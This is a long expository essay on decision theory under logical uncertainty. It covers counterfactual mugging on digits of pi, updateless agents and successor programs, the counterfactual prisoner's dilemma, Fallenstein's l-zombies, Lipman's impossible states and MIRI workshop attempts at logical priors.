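Dai raised the same problem for a single agent by asking Nesov about an agent that can change itself into one that will hand over control. Nesov asked why the agent should act now if it could decide later with more knowledge. Binding itself now might help an agent that expected to be short of computing power later, or that had to prove its intentions to others who could not follow its reasoning. Dai answered that the agent would have plenty of computing power later, and asked which decision theory would refuse the change. If the agent waits, it will no longer want to hand over control, so waiting is not a substitute for changing now.

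Slepnev returned to the puzzle in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), written after a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. It seems that a "stupid" agent that cannot calculate the digit should pay, and that a "smart" agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if a stupid agent has to write a smart one, it will write one that pays.

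A difference of opinion between an earlier and a later self is not always a fault. People change their plans when they learn more, and usually their earlier selves would have wanted them to. Suppose someone offers P the bet on the digit directly, without any predictor. P can calculate the digit and accept only if it is odd, which is worth

½ × 10,000 + ½ × 0 = 5,000

to the AI, or $50 more than accepting blindly. Here the AI wants P to use what it knows. In the mugging, a program that uses its knowledge to avoid losing $100 on an even digit also forfeits the $10,000 on an odd one, and its value to the AI falls from $4,950 to 0. Slepnev therefore wanted a decision theory that would calculate the digit when offered the direct bet but pay in the mugging regardless.

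The AI thus has a reason to replace its decision rule before the rule does any harm, so the rule is not reflectively consistent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) likewise call a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. They prove that an updateless agent that compares whole policies never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself. The proof assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends on what it does and not on how it decides. Every policy that includes a self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. In a fair world the two are equally good, so the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

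This theorem applies to an agent that evaluates everything by one prior. It does not cover an agent that follows Nesov's rule, because that agent changes its weights when it calculates the digit. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a similar result can hold for agents that are still working out the consequences of what they know.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), by Scott Garrabrant, explains why such agents are harder to handle. An agent that learns only from observation never becomes cleverer than it was at the start, so it can list a response to every possible observation and have its later selves follow the list without thinking. An agent that also learns by calculating will have later selves cleverer than itself. It cannot draw up such a list, so it has to hand control to a program it does not fully understand and still get that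 program to serve its original aims. This difficulty does not show up in Slepnev's puzzle, because the AI knows exactly which game P will play and has only one bit to choose.

People disagree about how much weight reflective consistency should carry. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* thought it decisive. The commenter argued that, by ordinary expected utility, an agent should accept an offer today to become something that pays tomorrow, so there is no point in studying theories that an AI would soon abandon. Demski was less sure that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty are compatible, and thought it might be necessary to give up reflective consistency and find another way to get what people had wanted from it.

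*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) raises a different objection, that the pi mugging is not a fair problem. If Omega predicts by editing an agent's calculations, the reward can depend on how well the agent has hidden those calculations rather than on what it does. The post concludes that such problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds. If that is right, an AI's wanting P to get the reward does not show that it cares about an impossible world. The AI still has no reason to write a program whose refusal Omega will predict.

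### Does the successor have to agree?

Even if the AI should write an agent that pays, P may still have no reason of its own to pay. A participant in the 2012 discussion thought that keeping the original weights was very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?" But the participant took Dai to be asking which decision theory to follow oneself, which seemed a much harder question.

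In a later exchange about the coin version, a critic similarly complained that the argument that paying does better on average cannot show that other branches matter, because the average already includes them. The reply was that people think about decision theory in advance, to guide their future selves, and that in advance both results are possible. The critic answered that one can just as easily imagine Omega appearing now, with no time to prepare. The complaint is harder to dismiss in the digit version, since P can prove that the branch with the $10,000 was never possible.

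A commenter on the bargaining problem came close to accepting both sides. The commenter argued that an agent that finds itself refusing Omega has no reason to regret it, because it has probably learned that its designers were luckier than they deserved. But the designers were still foolish to build an agent that refuses, in the commenter's view, and the agent should change itself and any successors to pay in future.

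The successor argument suggests an answer to Dai's question of which facts an agent should pretend not to know. Another commenter proposed that these be the facts its programmers were unsure of. Programmers who know the first digit of pi, or that 1 + 1 = 2, have no reason to write a program that pays when the offer depends on that fact. If they are unsure of the millionth digit, their AI may treat it as uncertain too. A fact that was hard for the programmers may later be as obvious to the AI as 2 + 2 = 4, but that doesn't justify refusing to pay. On this proposal, two agents that now know the same things should act differently if their programmers knew different amounts of mathematics.

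### One digit or a class of digits

Slepnev's other argument for paying was that about half of all digits are odd, so over many games payers average $4,950 per game and refusers average $0. Nesov replied that this brings in the players of other games, which is a fair answer to the argument from averages.

However, isolating the game does not answer the argument about the successor. The AI that writes P is betting on one digit, and it assigns a probability of one half because it does not know that digit. It would accept the bet even if Omega were certain never to play again. Isolation does matter to P, because if the game were one of a class, P could regard its $100 as the cost of a policy that wins real money in the others.

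The average also depends on how Omega picks its digits. Payers come out ahead only if more than one game in 101 has an odd digit. One participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises rewards if they are true. An agent should refuse to deal with this Omega, even if it cannot tell that any particular statement is false. Another participant considered an Omega equally likely to produce true and false statements. An agent might then pay even when the reward depends on a plain contradiction, as part of a policy that does well on average. As Nesov said, such an agent is choosing for the whole class of games.

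### Four agents, two of them impossible

Nesov suggests that the bargaining problem involves four agents, two of them impossible. If so, P would have a reason to pay that does not depend on any other game. The four would set aside the digit, which not all of them know, and agree on a joint policy.

Once the four agents disregard the digit, they reason from about as much information as the AI had when it wrote P. P could therefore reach the AI's answer without anyone binding it in advance. The mugging needs only two agents. One finds an even digit and hears Omega's request, and the other finds an odd digit and may receive the reward. If they give the two parities equal weight, they will choose to pay.

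Nesov and Dai both saw a resemblance to a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor, a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction before it chooses. Whatever the prediction is, the agent then gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent ends up worse off than one that never computed the prediction. Nesov described the bargaining problem similarly, as one where an agent loses by taking too much information into account, although its decision looks correct given that information.

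Dai thought the right answer was clearer in Agent Simulates Predictor, probably because an agent that takes only the opaque box receives $1,000,000, whereas an agent that pays when the digit is even never receives anything. P also has no reason to ignore the digit unless it already counts the impossible agent as a partner, so the suggestion will not persuade an agent that gives the impossible branch no weight.

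### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Demski uses this difference to separate two kinds of updateless choice. In "all-upside" cases, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent does better in its actual situation by choosing as its earlier self would have wanted. In "mixed-upside" cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether the choice is good depends on the prior.

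Chris Leong and Slepnev independently turned the mugging into an all-upside case, now known as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. It is the symmetrical mugging described earlier, in which Omega asks for $100 on either result and pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other. The agent has four policies, with these gains in dollars:

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | 9,900 | 9,900 |
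| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

After heads, an agent that takes its response to tails as given will save $100 by refusing, whatever that response is. It can reason the same way after tails. An agent that reasons this way after both results never pays and gets nothing, much as two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma do worse than if both had cooperated.

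This agent has done badly even if the unreal branch gets no weight. Suppose the coin landed heads, so heads has a weight of 1 and tails a weight of 0. Never paying is still worth $0, and always paying is worth $9,900. Paying only on tails looks better still, at $10,000, and the agent might refuse because it hopes to be following that policy. But if the coin had landed tails, the same agent would have given all its weight to tails and refused for the same kind of reason. Omega foresees that refusal and therefore pays the agent nothing.

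Leong at first assumed that the game could not work with a digit of pi, since only one parity is consistent. In *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020), Leong answers that Omega only has to predict what the agent would do if it received a certain input, and an input can describe an impossible situation. Omega can predict what the agent would do if told that an even digit is odd, so always paying still earns $9,900 in the actual world and never paying earns nothing.

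An agent that can check the digit may do even better by paying only when Omega's statement is false. The real agent hears a true statement and keeps its $100, but Omega predicts its response to a false one, which is to pay, so the agent collects the full $10,000. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an agent that bluffs Omega this way in the ordinary pi mugging. The logical version of the dilemma therefore proves that always paying is better than never paying, but not that an agent with a good calculator should pay. If Omega also alters the agent's calculation to agree with the false statement, the bluff fails, and the most an agent can guarantee itself, whether the digit is odd or even, is $9,900.

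Some readers doubted that the dilemma bears on the original mugging. Demski pointed out that an evidential agent also gets the $9,900 if it thinks its responses to the two results are correlated closely enough. Demski added that someone might pay in the dilemma because paying is better in the branch they are in, and the dilemma gives such a person no reason to care about other branches. Another critic argued that one can consistently pay in the dilemma for one's own benefit and refuse in the mugging, where only a counterfactual self could benefit.

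Leong accepted that paying in one game does not commit anyone to paying in the other, but still thought that the dilemma refuted a common objection to paying in the mugging. The objection is that whatever an agent knows before it decides must stay true in every alternative it considers, so an agent that has seen heads would consider only alternatives in which the coin landed heads. Leong later agreed that this principle alone does not make the agent refuse in the dilemma, because Omega's prediction may still vary with the agent's choice while the coin stays heads. The agent refuses only if it also treats its response to tails as independent of its response to heads.

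Leong suggested asking for $200 after tails instead of $100, to weaken the link between the two responses. The agent could then no longer infer what it would do after tails just from knowing that it decides consistently. Always paying would still earn $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails. But an agent that understood its own reasoning might well expect to treat both sums alike, since each is tiny compared with the reward.

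Leong's later version, in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, has higher stakes. Omega seals its prediction in an envelope, tells the agent how the coin landed and asks for $1. If Omega predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way, it does $1 million worth of damage to the agent. One reader objected that the other hypothetical does not exist and so does not matter. Another replied that Omega would correctly predict that an agent who reasons this way would refuse, and would do the damage. The first reader had treated the punishment as happening in the unreal branch, but it happens to the real agent.

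Nesov could agree that one should pay here and still give the impossible branch zero weight. Zero weight removes whatever the agent would gain or lose in that branch, but the agent must still count the effect that a prediction about the branch has on the actual world. The dilemma therefore refutes a stronger view than Nesov's, that an agent may ignore everything about an impossible branch. The dilemma also removes the conflict between the AI and P. A payer earns the AI $9,900 on either parity, so writing one is no longer a gamble, and P is $9,900 better off than a program that always refuses. In the pi mugging, a payer that finds an even digit is $100 worse off than a refuser, and only a reward in the impossible branch could make up for the loss.

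## Can an agent care about a branch that does not exist?

An agent that sees that the digit is even can justify paying in the pi mugging only if it cares about the odd branch for its own sake or has some reason to doubt that it is in the real branch.

### Priors as degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) considers four things the weights on possible worlds might mean. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Perhaps all are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in. Some worlds might be more real than others, with the weights measuring how real each is. Or all might be real, with the weights measuring how much the agent cares about each. An agent makes the same choices whether it thinks one world half as likely as another or cares about it half as much.

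Dai's main objection to all four interpretations is that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior should represent total ignorance, since the agent has not yet observed anything, but any prior contains some information. One candidate, the universal prior, treats each world as the output of a program and in effect halves the program's weight for every extra bit of length, which favours simple worlds. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to prefer one language to another. Dai leans towards the caring interpretation because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but admits that this may just add another hard problem to the existing ones about values.

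A commenter asked why, given so much freedom, people shouldn't care only about worlds where everything happens to go well. Dai replied by asking whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If you wouldn't, you already care about the worlds where the tickets lose. The commenter thought this was a good point. A person who cared only about the winning worlds would be no more likely to win, and would be disregarding all the worlds where they ended up poor.

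The caring interpretation lets an agent pay in the coin mugging without believing anything false, but the same kind of defence works for almost anything. The LessWrong user kokotajlod raised this problem in a comment on Benya's 2014 post *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, which discusses a multiverse in which all mathematically possible worlds exist equally. Suppose you believe that a teapot orbits the sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so large that every physically possible thing happens somewhere. You could then say you care mostly about the copies of you whose solar systems contain such a teapot, and no telescope observation could show that you were wrong.

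Scott Garrabrant, who defended the caring interpretation in that discussion, accepted that there is no objective difference in principle between the teapot and a preference for simple worlds. Garrabrant compared the preference to a moral conviction. From Garrabrant's point of view, simple worlds really are more important, just as killing really is bad, and both would remain true if Garrabrant's opinion changed. kokotajlod still counted this against the view, because two groups with different weights could expect different results from an experiment and go on disagreeing whatever happened. The group whose prediction failed would say that it was evidently in a world it had cared less about. An agent that cares about the branch where a digit is odd can respond in the same way when it calculates that the digit is even.

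The caring interpretation also does not yet cover the odd digit, because Dai's list includes only possible worlds. A reader of Dai's post objected to the word "possible", arguing that many things seem possible only because we haven't worked out all the consequences of what we know. If the digit is even, the odd branch is one of these. Someone else on LessWrong was uneasy about extending the caring interpretation to such branches. If priors are a kind of preference, they worried, perhaps a thing is logically impossible only because nobody cares about the worlds where it happens. An agent can avoid that conclusion by letting arithmetic determine what is possible and its values determine what matters, but then it has to care about something it knows is impossible.

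### The penny test

A participant in the discussion of *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggested that people already care about impossible cases. In the participant's sense, you "care" about a hypothetical if you would pay a penny today, unconditionally, to prevent your loved ones from dying in it. For a distant digit of pi, you would presumably pay one penny to protect them in the case where the digit is even and another to protect them in the case where it is odd, even though you know that one of these cases is provably impossible. The participant added that if you had only limited time to run a decision theory, you would not want one that discarded these facts about what you care about.

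The other person in the exchange thought that describing this in terms of caring or in terms of existence would lead to the same conclusions. That seems right as long as the digit is unknown. Someone who places no value on impossible branches would also pay both pennies, because one of them protects real people and there is no way to tell which. Paying both therefore doesn't show whether someone cares about the impossible branch or just doesn't know which branch is impossible.

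Repeating the test after the person has calculated the digit could separate the two. Suppose the digit is even, and someone offers to protect the person's loved ones in the odd case for another penny. A person who paid only out of ignorance would now refuse, while one who cares about the odd branch itself would still pay. Most people would probably refuse. But they would probably also refuse the same offer about heads after seeing a coin land tails, if they believed that it landed heads nowhere, so their refusal doesn't show that they treat mathematics differently from coins.

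Even a person who paid again might do so only because they doubt the calculation. If the calculation has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the penny is worth paying as long as they value their loved ones' lives at more than $10,000. At one in a billion, the figure is $10 million, which many people would still accept. The pi mugging is a better test because the chance of error would have to be at least about 1% to justify paying.

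The remark about running a decision theory is closer to the argument about writing a successor. That argument gives people a reason to want their future selves to care about other branches, but it does not show that they already care.

An agent that does care about both parities still has to decide how much to care about each. A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI alignment, illustrates this with a tower of five 2s,

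2^(2^(2^(2^2)))

which has almost 20,000 digits and begins with a 2. Omega calculates the first digit and asks for $10 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $9, provided that the agent would have paid on an even digit. For an agent that cares equally about the two parities, paying is worth

0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 = −$0.50

so it should refuse. The post's author argues that neither branch can settle how much each one matters, since each is the true one from its own point of view. The agent should instead ask what probabilities it would have assigned if it had not known the digit. Large numbers of this kind tend to begin with low digits, a regularity known as Benford's law, which gives a probability of 39.11% for an even first digit. Paying is then worth

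0.6089 × 9 − 0.3911 × 10 ≈ $1.57

and the agent should pay. The word "care" does little work in this solution. The agent gets its weights by imagining that it is still ignorant, so they are its old probabilities under another name. If it treats them as a matter of taste instead, it can just as well choose one half and refuse.

### Statements and structures

Slepnev proposed that an AI's logical prior would encode its creator's "logical degrees of caring" about mathematical statements, much as an ordinary prior encodes degrees of caring about physics. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* called this a type error because it applies caring to the wrong kind of thing. The commenter argued that a statement is a way of referring to a collection of structures, so it belongs to the agent's map, not the territory. Someone who cares about the physical world might come to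 care about abstract structures too, such as a world that a program would generate, but it would be a mistake to care about the sentences that describe them. The commenter allowed that an agent might have a prior over structures and use statements to express it.

When applied to the digit, this objection leads to Nesov's conclusion by a different route. There is no structure in which the ordinary rules of arithmetic hold and the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. The statement that it is odd therefore refers to an empty collection, and an agent that assigns weights only to structures has nothing to weight. The objection doesn't affect the coin, because a world where the coin lands heads is a structure even if it isn't real.

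Another commenter suspected that people who claim to care about something that doesn't exist are picturing something that does and labelling it nonexistent. People may do this with the coin, imagining a complete world in which it lands heads and then adding that the world isn't real. They can't do the same with the digit, because any world they imagine in enough detail to include the calculation will have an even digit.

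Garrabrant's own example shows that an agent can care a lot about unreal structures without caring about impossible ones. In an imaginary dialogue, one speaker describes a civilization that evolves in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. The creatures have just discovered how to build a doomsday device. The second speaker hopes they survive, and keeps hoping after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation. The second speaker would care much less if the rule took millions of bits to describe, and doesn't think "existence" means anything beyond these preferences.

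Whether the creatures survive is a mathematical fact, because the rule and the starting position determine it, just as the definition of pi determines its digits. Suppose the second speaker worked it out and found that they all die. Imagining a branch where the same rule and starting position let them live would be little comfort. Hoping that they survive means hoping that the mathematics comes out a certain way, and that hope would be pointless if the opposite result counted as a second world with its own value.

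Some structures come close to containing an odd digit. A program could generate a world in which every attempt to calculate the 10,000th digit of pi, including Omega's, wrongly gives an odd answer. Omega would hand out the reward in that world, so an agent that cares about all structures has some reason to pay for its sake. With Nesov's payoffs, the agent should pay if the tampered world has more than 1% of the weight of the ordinary one. Under the universal prior, a program that is only seven bits longer has less than 1% of the weight, and it would take far more than seven bits to single out one digit and falsify every calculation of it, so the agent should refuse.

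One possible answer to the type-error objection is that an agent has only its map to work with. Nesov argued along these lines in the comments on Benya's post. An agent acts the same way in every world where it has the same map, so it gains nothing by distinguishing between those worlds, and its probabilities or degrees of caring apply to the events the map describes. An agent that has not calculated the digit has both parities on its map and can give weight to each. But once it has calculated the digit, it can correct the map, and Nesov's argument gives no reason to keep the uncorrected version.

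In his notes on logical priors, Slepnev lets the agent care about theories that may be inconsistent, such as ordinary arithmetic plus the statement that the billionth digit of pi is even. The physicist Max Tegmark calls all mathematical structures together "level 4", and Slepnev wonders whether an agent might need a "level 5" that includes inconsistent theories. But an agent that cares equally about the two parities would also accept an ordinary bet on the digit without first calculating whether it would win, so it still needs a rule for when to calculate.

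### People whom nobody runs

An agent that cares only about what is real might still have a reason to pay if it cannot be sure that it is real itself. To explore this idea, Benja Fallenstein (Benya on LessWrong) invented "l-zombies", short for logical zombies. A philosophical zombie has an ordinary human body and brain but no consciousness. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. There is a program that would compute this person's thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", but nobody ever runs it, so the person is never conscious.

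Fallenstein doubts that any l-zombies exist, because the universe may well be large enough to contain every physically possible brain. The idea is still useful for asking how someone in a smaller universe should reason. In such a universe, most mathematically possible people would be l-zombies, and an l-zombie's program contains the same argument for its own existence that a real person would give. If you could not use your experience as evidence, you would have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie.

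Fallenstein thinks you may reason "I am having this experience, so I exist". If everyone reasons this way, the l-zombies reach a false conclusion, but nobody ever experiences their mistake. The mistake also does no harm, provided nothing in the real world depends on what the l-zombies would do.

In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. It tells you that the coin landed heads and lets you choose whether it creates a friendly AI, meaning one that is good for humanity, or destroys humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted which you would choose if the coin landed heads. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it predicted.

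| Your choice on hearing "heads" | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Create a friendly AI | Friendly AI | Humanity destroyed |
| Destroy humanity | Humanity destroyed | Friendly AI |

Omega would also have destroyed humanity after tails if it had been unable to make a confident prediction, so being unpredictable does not protect humanity. A policy of choosing destruction gives humanity a 99.9% chance of survival, while a policy of choosing the friendly AI gives it a 0.1% chance.

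If the coin lands tails, the version of you who would have heard Omega announce heads is an l-zombie, and humanity's survival depends on what it would choose. Suppose it would reason that it is conscious of hearing "heads", so the coin must have landed heads and it is safe to ask for the friendly AI. Omega foresees this and destroys humanity. The l-zombie's false belief that it exists is no longer harmless, so Fallenstein's justification for updating on experience fails. Fallenstein concludes that you should choose destruction, because the mathematical process that makes your decision is the same whether or not anybody runs it and so has no evidence about how the coin landed.

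Fallenstein's argument works even if only real events matter morally, because the decision process is uncertain which events are real and gives tails a probability of 99.9%. Still, a conscious person who follows the advice will destroy humanity and save nobody. Fallenstein thinks that such a person should make the choice and be deeply sad about it. It would be a mistake to feel cheerful about having probably saved humanity, because the only person who could feel that way is the one in the world that is about to end.

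The argument also goes further than the one about writing a successor. In 2010, Fallenstein thought the only reason to choose destruction was that you would have wanted to turn yourself into someone who would choose it. Fallenstein then imagined that Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple after tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so you would never have wanted to change yourself in this way. On the earlier view, you should therefore ask for the friendly AI. Fallenstein later thought that destruction is probably the right choice here too, because an l-zombie would remember the same ordinary-looking star system.

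One commenter, whose view was closer to Fallenstein's earlier one, argued that a rational agent would have bound itself in advance so firmly that it could not choose the friendly AI, but that anyone who finds they can choose it should do so, because they have evidently failed to bind themselves and there is no point in acting as if they had succeeded. Another commenter thought the answer depends on what the agent wants. If it stops caring about events in any world where it doesn't physically exist, the real agent and the l-zombie have conflicting goals and would need to bargain. If its goals don't depend on its own existence, it is unclear why its existence should affect the decision. The second case fits Fallenstein's example better, since someone who wants humanity to survive would normally want this whether or not they exist themselves.

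### Does predicting people bring them to life?

Several readers objected that an l-zombie cannot influence anything, because Omega has to work through its program to find out what it would choose, which is the same as running it. One reader imagined a program taking part in a conversation by text, where a person works out the program's answer to each question and sends it back. If the conversation is convincing, it is hard to see in what sense nobody has run the program. The reader also described a computer owner who denies having a JavaScript interpreter and has only a tool that examines JavaScript code, determines what the output would be, and displays it. That tool is an interpreter.

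Fallenstein replied that Omega might not need to work through the program. For example, it could predict with high confidence what a well-known LessWrong writer would do from the writer's published comments. Another participant gave a simpler example. If a program has returned 2 for 1, 10 for 5 and 200 for 100, you can predict that it will return 20,000 for 10,000 without having seen its code. You do this by running your own model of the program, which may be much simpler than the program itself. You can also prove that some programs will never stop, which you could not discover by running them.

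The reader with the JavaScript example answered that a sufficiently detailed analysis eventually becomes equivalent to running the program. That seems right, but Omega can stop before then, because it only needs to know what the person would choose and can learn this without reproducing the thoughts that lead to the choice. Garrabrant added that a decision procedure has an output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it. A critic replied that running a program does change some facts about it, including whether anyone is conscious. The two claims are compatible. Omega's prediction depends on the output, which is the same whether or not anyone runs the program, and the person is an l-zombie only if nobody has run it.

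Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't make the friendly AI the better choice. If Omega has to run your program to predict you, someone who hears "heads" may be the simulation. In 1,000 games, Omega would run 1,000 simulations, and on average only one real person would hear "heads". Almost everyone who heard it would be a simulation whose answer decides what happens after tails. You would then be unsure whether you are the simulation or the real person, instead of whether you exist. Someone who reasons from these numbers should still choose destruction.

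### An agent that could not have existed

An l-zombie is possible but unrealized. Its program is consistent, and there is a fact about what it would output if it were told that the coin landed heads. The same is true of an agent that hears a false report about pi and has to take Omega's word for the digit, so it has the same reason to pay as the agent in the coin version.

The argument does not apply to an agent that calculates the digit, because a program calculates the same digit whether or not anybody runs it. An l-zombie whose program does arithmetic correctly is right about pi, even though it may be wrong about whether it exists, how a coin landed or what colour Alpha Centauri is. An agent that might be an l-zombie can therefore treat the coin and the digit differently, just as an agent that might be a simulation can.

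The agent must be sure it has actually done the calculation. Fallenstein points out that some mathematically possible people start out with memories of evidence they never saw. Some of them must remember finding that an odd digit was even. An agent that relies on such a memory could therefore be wrong about the digit, and so could an agent whose digit test Omega has edited. But these are possible agents with false beliefs about pi, in worlds where pi has its usual digits.

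An agent that correctly finds an odd digit to be even is harder to make sense of. No program does this, so there is not even an l-zombie whose choice Omega could predict. Omega can still adopt a rule that assigns such an agent a choice, for example by comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, a real agent may then gain or lose $10,000 because of what the rule implies about its impossible counterpart. An agent that doesn't know the digit therefore has a good reason to want the rule to classify it as a payer. An agent that has correctly calculated that the digit is even knows that Omega will not hand out a reward, so what the rule implies about it no longer affects anyone real.

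## Can expected value be computed over logically impossible worlds?

To value the policy of paying in the pi mugging, an agent needs to know the weight of a branch that may be contradictory and the policy's earnings in that branch. Standard expected utility theory supplies neither. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its best-known axioms, raised the problem in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, he noted, a person who had to bet money on a remote digit of pi would first have to calculate it, even if the calculation cost more than the bet could win. Savage suspected that any attempt to improve the theory on this point would end in paradox, but he could not prove it. The leading theories of rational choice still assume that an agent can perform every relevant computation, as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023).

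An agent could let its probabilities violate the usual laws of probability and correct them as it learns. For example, it might treat an unknown mathematical constant as if it were a physical quantity, estimate it by random sampling, and update on the results using Bayes' theorem. But the agent needs to know how likely each result is for each value of the constant, and random sampling will not determine the constant's 10,000th digit. The other approach is to keep the formula for expected value and add impossible worlds to the sum.

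### Impossible states

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) takes this second approach. An agent is logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows from what it knows. In Lipman's example, someone can take either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1. A person who thinks all ten digits are equally likely values the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180, and a cautious person might reasonably prefer the $100.

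The standard theory cannot describe that caution. It treats an option as a function that assigns a result to each state, where a state is a complete and consistent description of how the world might be. The digit is the same in every consistent state, so the theory cannot distinguish the box from a certain $200. Lipman credits Jaakko Hintikka, among others, with observing that either the agent knows all the logical consequences of its knowledge or some of the states are inconsistent.

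Simply adding inconsistent states creates new difficulties. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each could have any value, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states where there is only one possibility. The agent would have to compare every way of assigning sums of money to those states, which is a strange requirement for an agent with limited reasoning ability. Savage's axioms also require sensible preferences given any set of states, but it is hard to know what someone should prefer on learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b $10 more than c, and c $10 more than a.

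Lipman therefore works backwards from the agent's choices. The model starts with the consistent states and the agent's preferences given each consistent body of information. If the agent reacts differently to two logically equivalent pieces of information, the model adds an impossible state where one of them is true and the other is not. If the agent prefers the $100 to the box, there must be a state where the box is empty. The agent then ranks each option f, given information I, by

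E[u(h(f)(s)) | I]

where s ranges over the possible and impossible states in which I is true, u is utility, and h extends the option by giving it a result in the impossible states too.

Lipman proves that fairly weak conditions on the agent's preferences are enough for such a representation. One condition is that an agent that learns B from A, and C from B, must also learn C from A. This excludes an important kind of agent, one that has time for either step but not both. The agent that cannot reach the 10,000th digit of pi seems to be of this kind, because each step of the calculation is easy.

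The model also doesn't tell an agent whether to pay Omega. Lipman requires only that h reproduce the agent's choices. The value of paying in the odd branch therefore comes from the agent's preferences, so an agent that is still deciding can't use the model to find it. The expected value also depends on what the agent knows. Under one of the assumptions in Lipman's proof, an agent that has fully recognized which possible state it is in ranks options only by their results in that state. If the digit is even, paying loses $100 in that state. Lipman's impossible states represent the agent's ignorance and stop mattering once that ignorance is gone, which fits Nesov's zero-value claim better than Slepnev's proposal to freeze the original weights.

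### Three attempts at a logical prior

Participants in the 2013 MIRI workshop wanted weights that an agent could keep after calculating the digit. They needed a logical prior, which gives weight to mathematical possibilities, including some that are contradictory. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes three attempts to build one, based mostly on ideas from Slepnev and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher.

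The first attempt adapted a method by Benja Fallenstein and Christiano for spreading probability over consistent theories. The method starts with an empty theory and goes through all possible axioms in turn. If the theory already proves or refutes an axiom, the method skips it. Otherwise, it adds the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms has some chance of emerging, but no consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic can prove that a digit of pi is different from its actual value.

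To let in contradictory theories, the participants tried requiring only local consistency, meaning that a theory has no short proof of a contradiction. Ordinary arithmetic plus a false statement about a distant digit can pass this test. But the construction can get stuck. Suppose that "short" means at most 100 steps, and that adding an axiom A to a theory T leads to a contradiction in 80 steps, while adding not-A leads to one in 90. Combining the two proofs shows that T is itself contradictory, but takes about 170 steps, so T passes the test. The construction then can't add either A or not-A, whereas if T were fully consistent, at least one of them would be safe to add. The participants considered going back and adjusting the earlier probabilities, but abandoned the idea because it seemed hard to guarantee that the probabilities would settle rather than oscillate.

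In the second attempt, they graded theories by how close they come to consistency. One chooses a probability distribution over local consistency constraints, such as a ban on containing both a particular sentence and its negation. The "quality" of a complete theory is the probability that it satisfies a constraint drawn at random, so a consistent theory has quality 1. The quality of a statement, q(A), is the highest quality of any theory that includes it. "If A were so, B would be so" then counts as true if

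q(A and B) = q(A)

The idea is that the most nearly consistent theory that includes A also includes B.

This definition gives bad results even for an antecedent that is not contradictory. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and Con(PA) is the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot settle Con(PA), so adding either Con(PA) or its negation produces a consistent theory. Hence

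q(PA) = q(PA and Con(PA)) = q(PA and not-Con(PA)) = 1

and the definition makes PA counterfactually imply both that PA is consistent and that it is not. The same thing happens whenever two theories tie for the highest quality. If the best theories with an odd digit include one where Omega pays the reward and an equally good one where it does not, the agent gets both answers, much as it does under vacuism.

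The third attempt used the lengths of proofs. Under the rule proposed for Omega's predictions, the conditional with the shortest proof simply wins. At the workshop, every proof counted, but longer ones counted for less. Let A() be the agent's program and U() the program that contains it and returns a utility. Suppose that there are proofs of "if A() = a, then U() = u" for several values of u, with lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, and that P(L) gets smaller as L grows. The first value of u then has probability

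P(L₁) / (P(L₁) + P(L₂) + …)

For example, suppose P halves with each extra proof step. A natural proof of what an action would lead to might take 10 steps. A spurious proof, which first proves that the agent does not take the action and then derives an absurd result from that, might take 20. The natural answer then has probability 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

The formula resembles Bayes' theorem, and the participants found an interpretation under which it is an application of the theorem. They imagined generating random proofs in PA, with probabilities that depend on length, and discarding the invalid ones. Each remaining proof of "X implies Y" is an arrow from X to Y. The conditional probability P(U() = u | A() = a) is the probability that a random arrow ends at "U() = u", given that it starts at "A() = a" and ends at some statement about the value of U(). For each action, these probabilities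 add up to 1. For the action the agent takes, the actual utility has probability 1.

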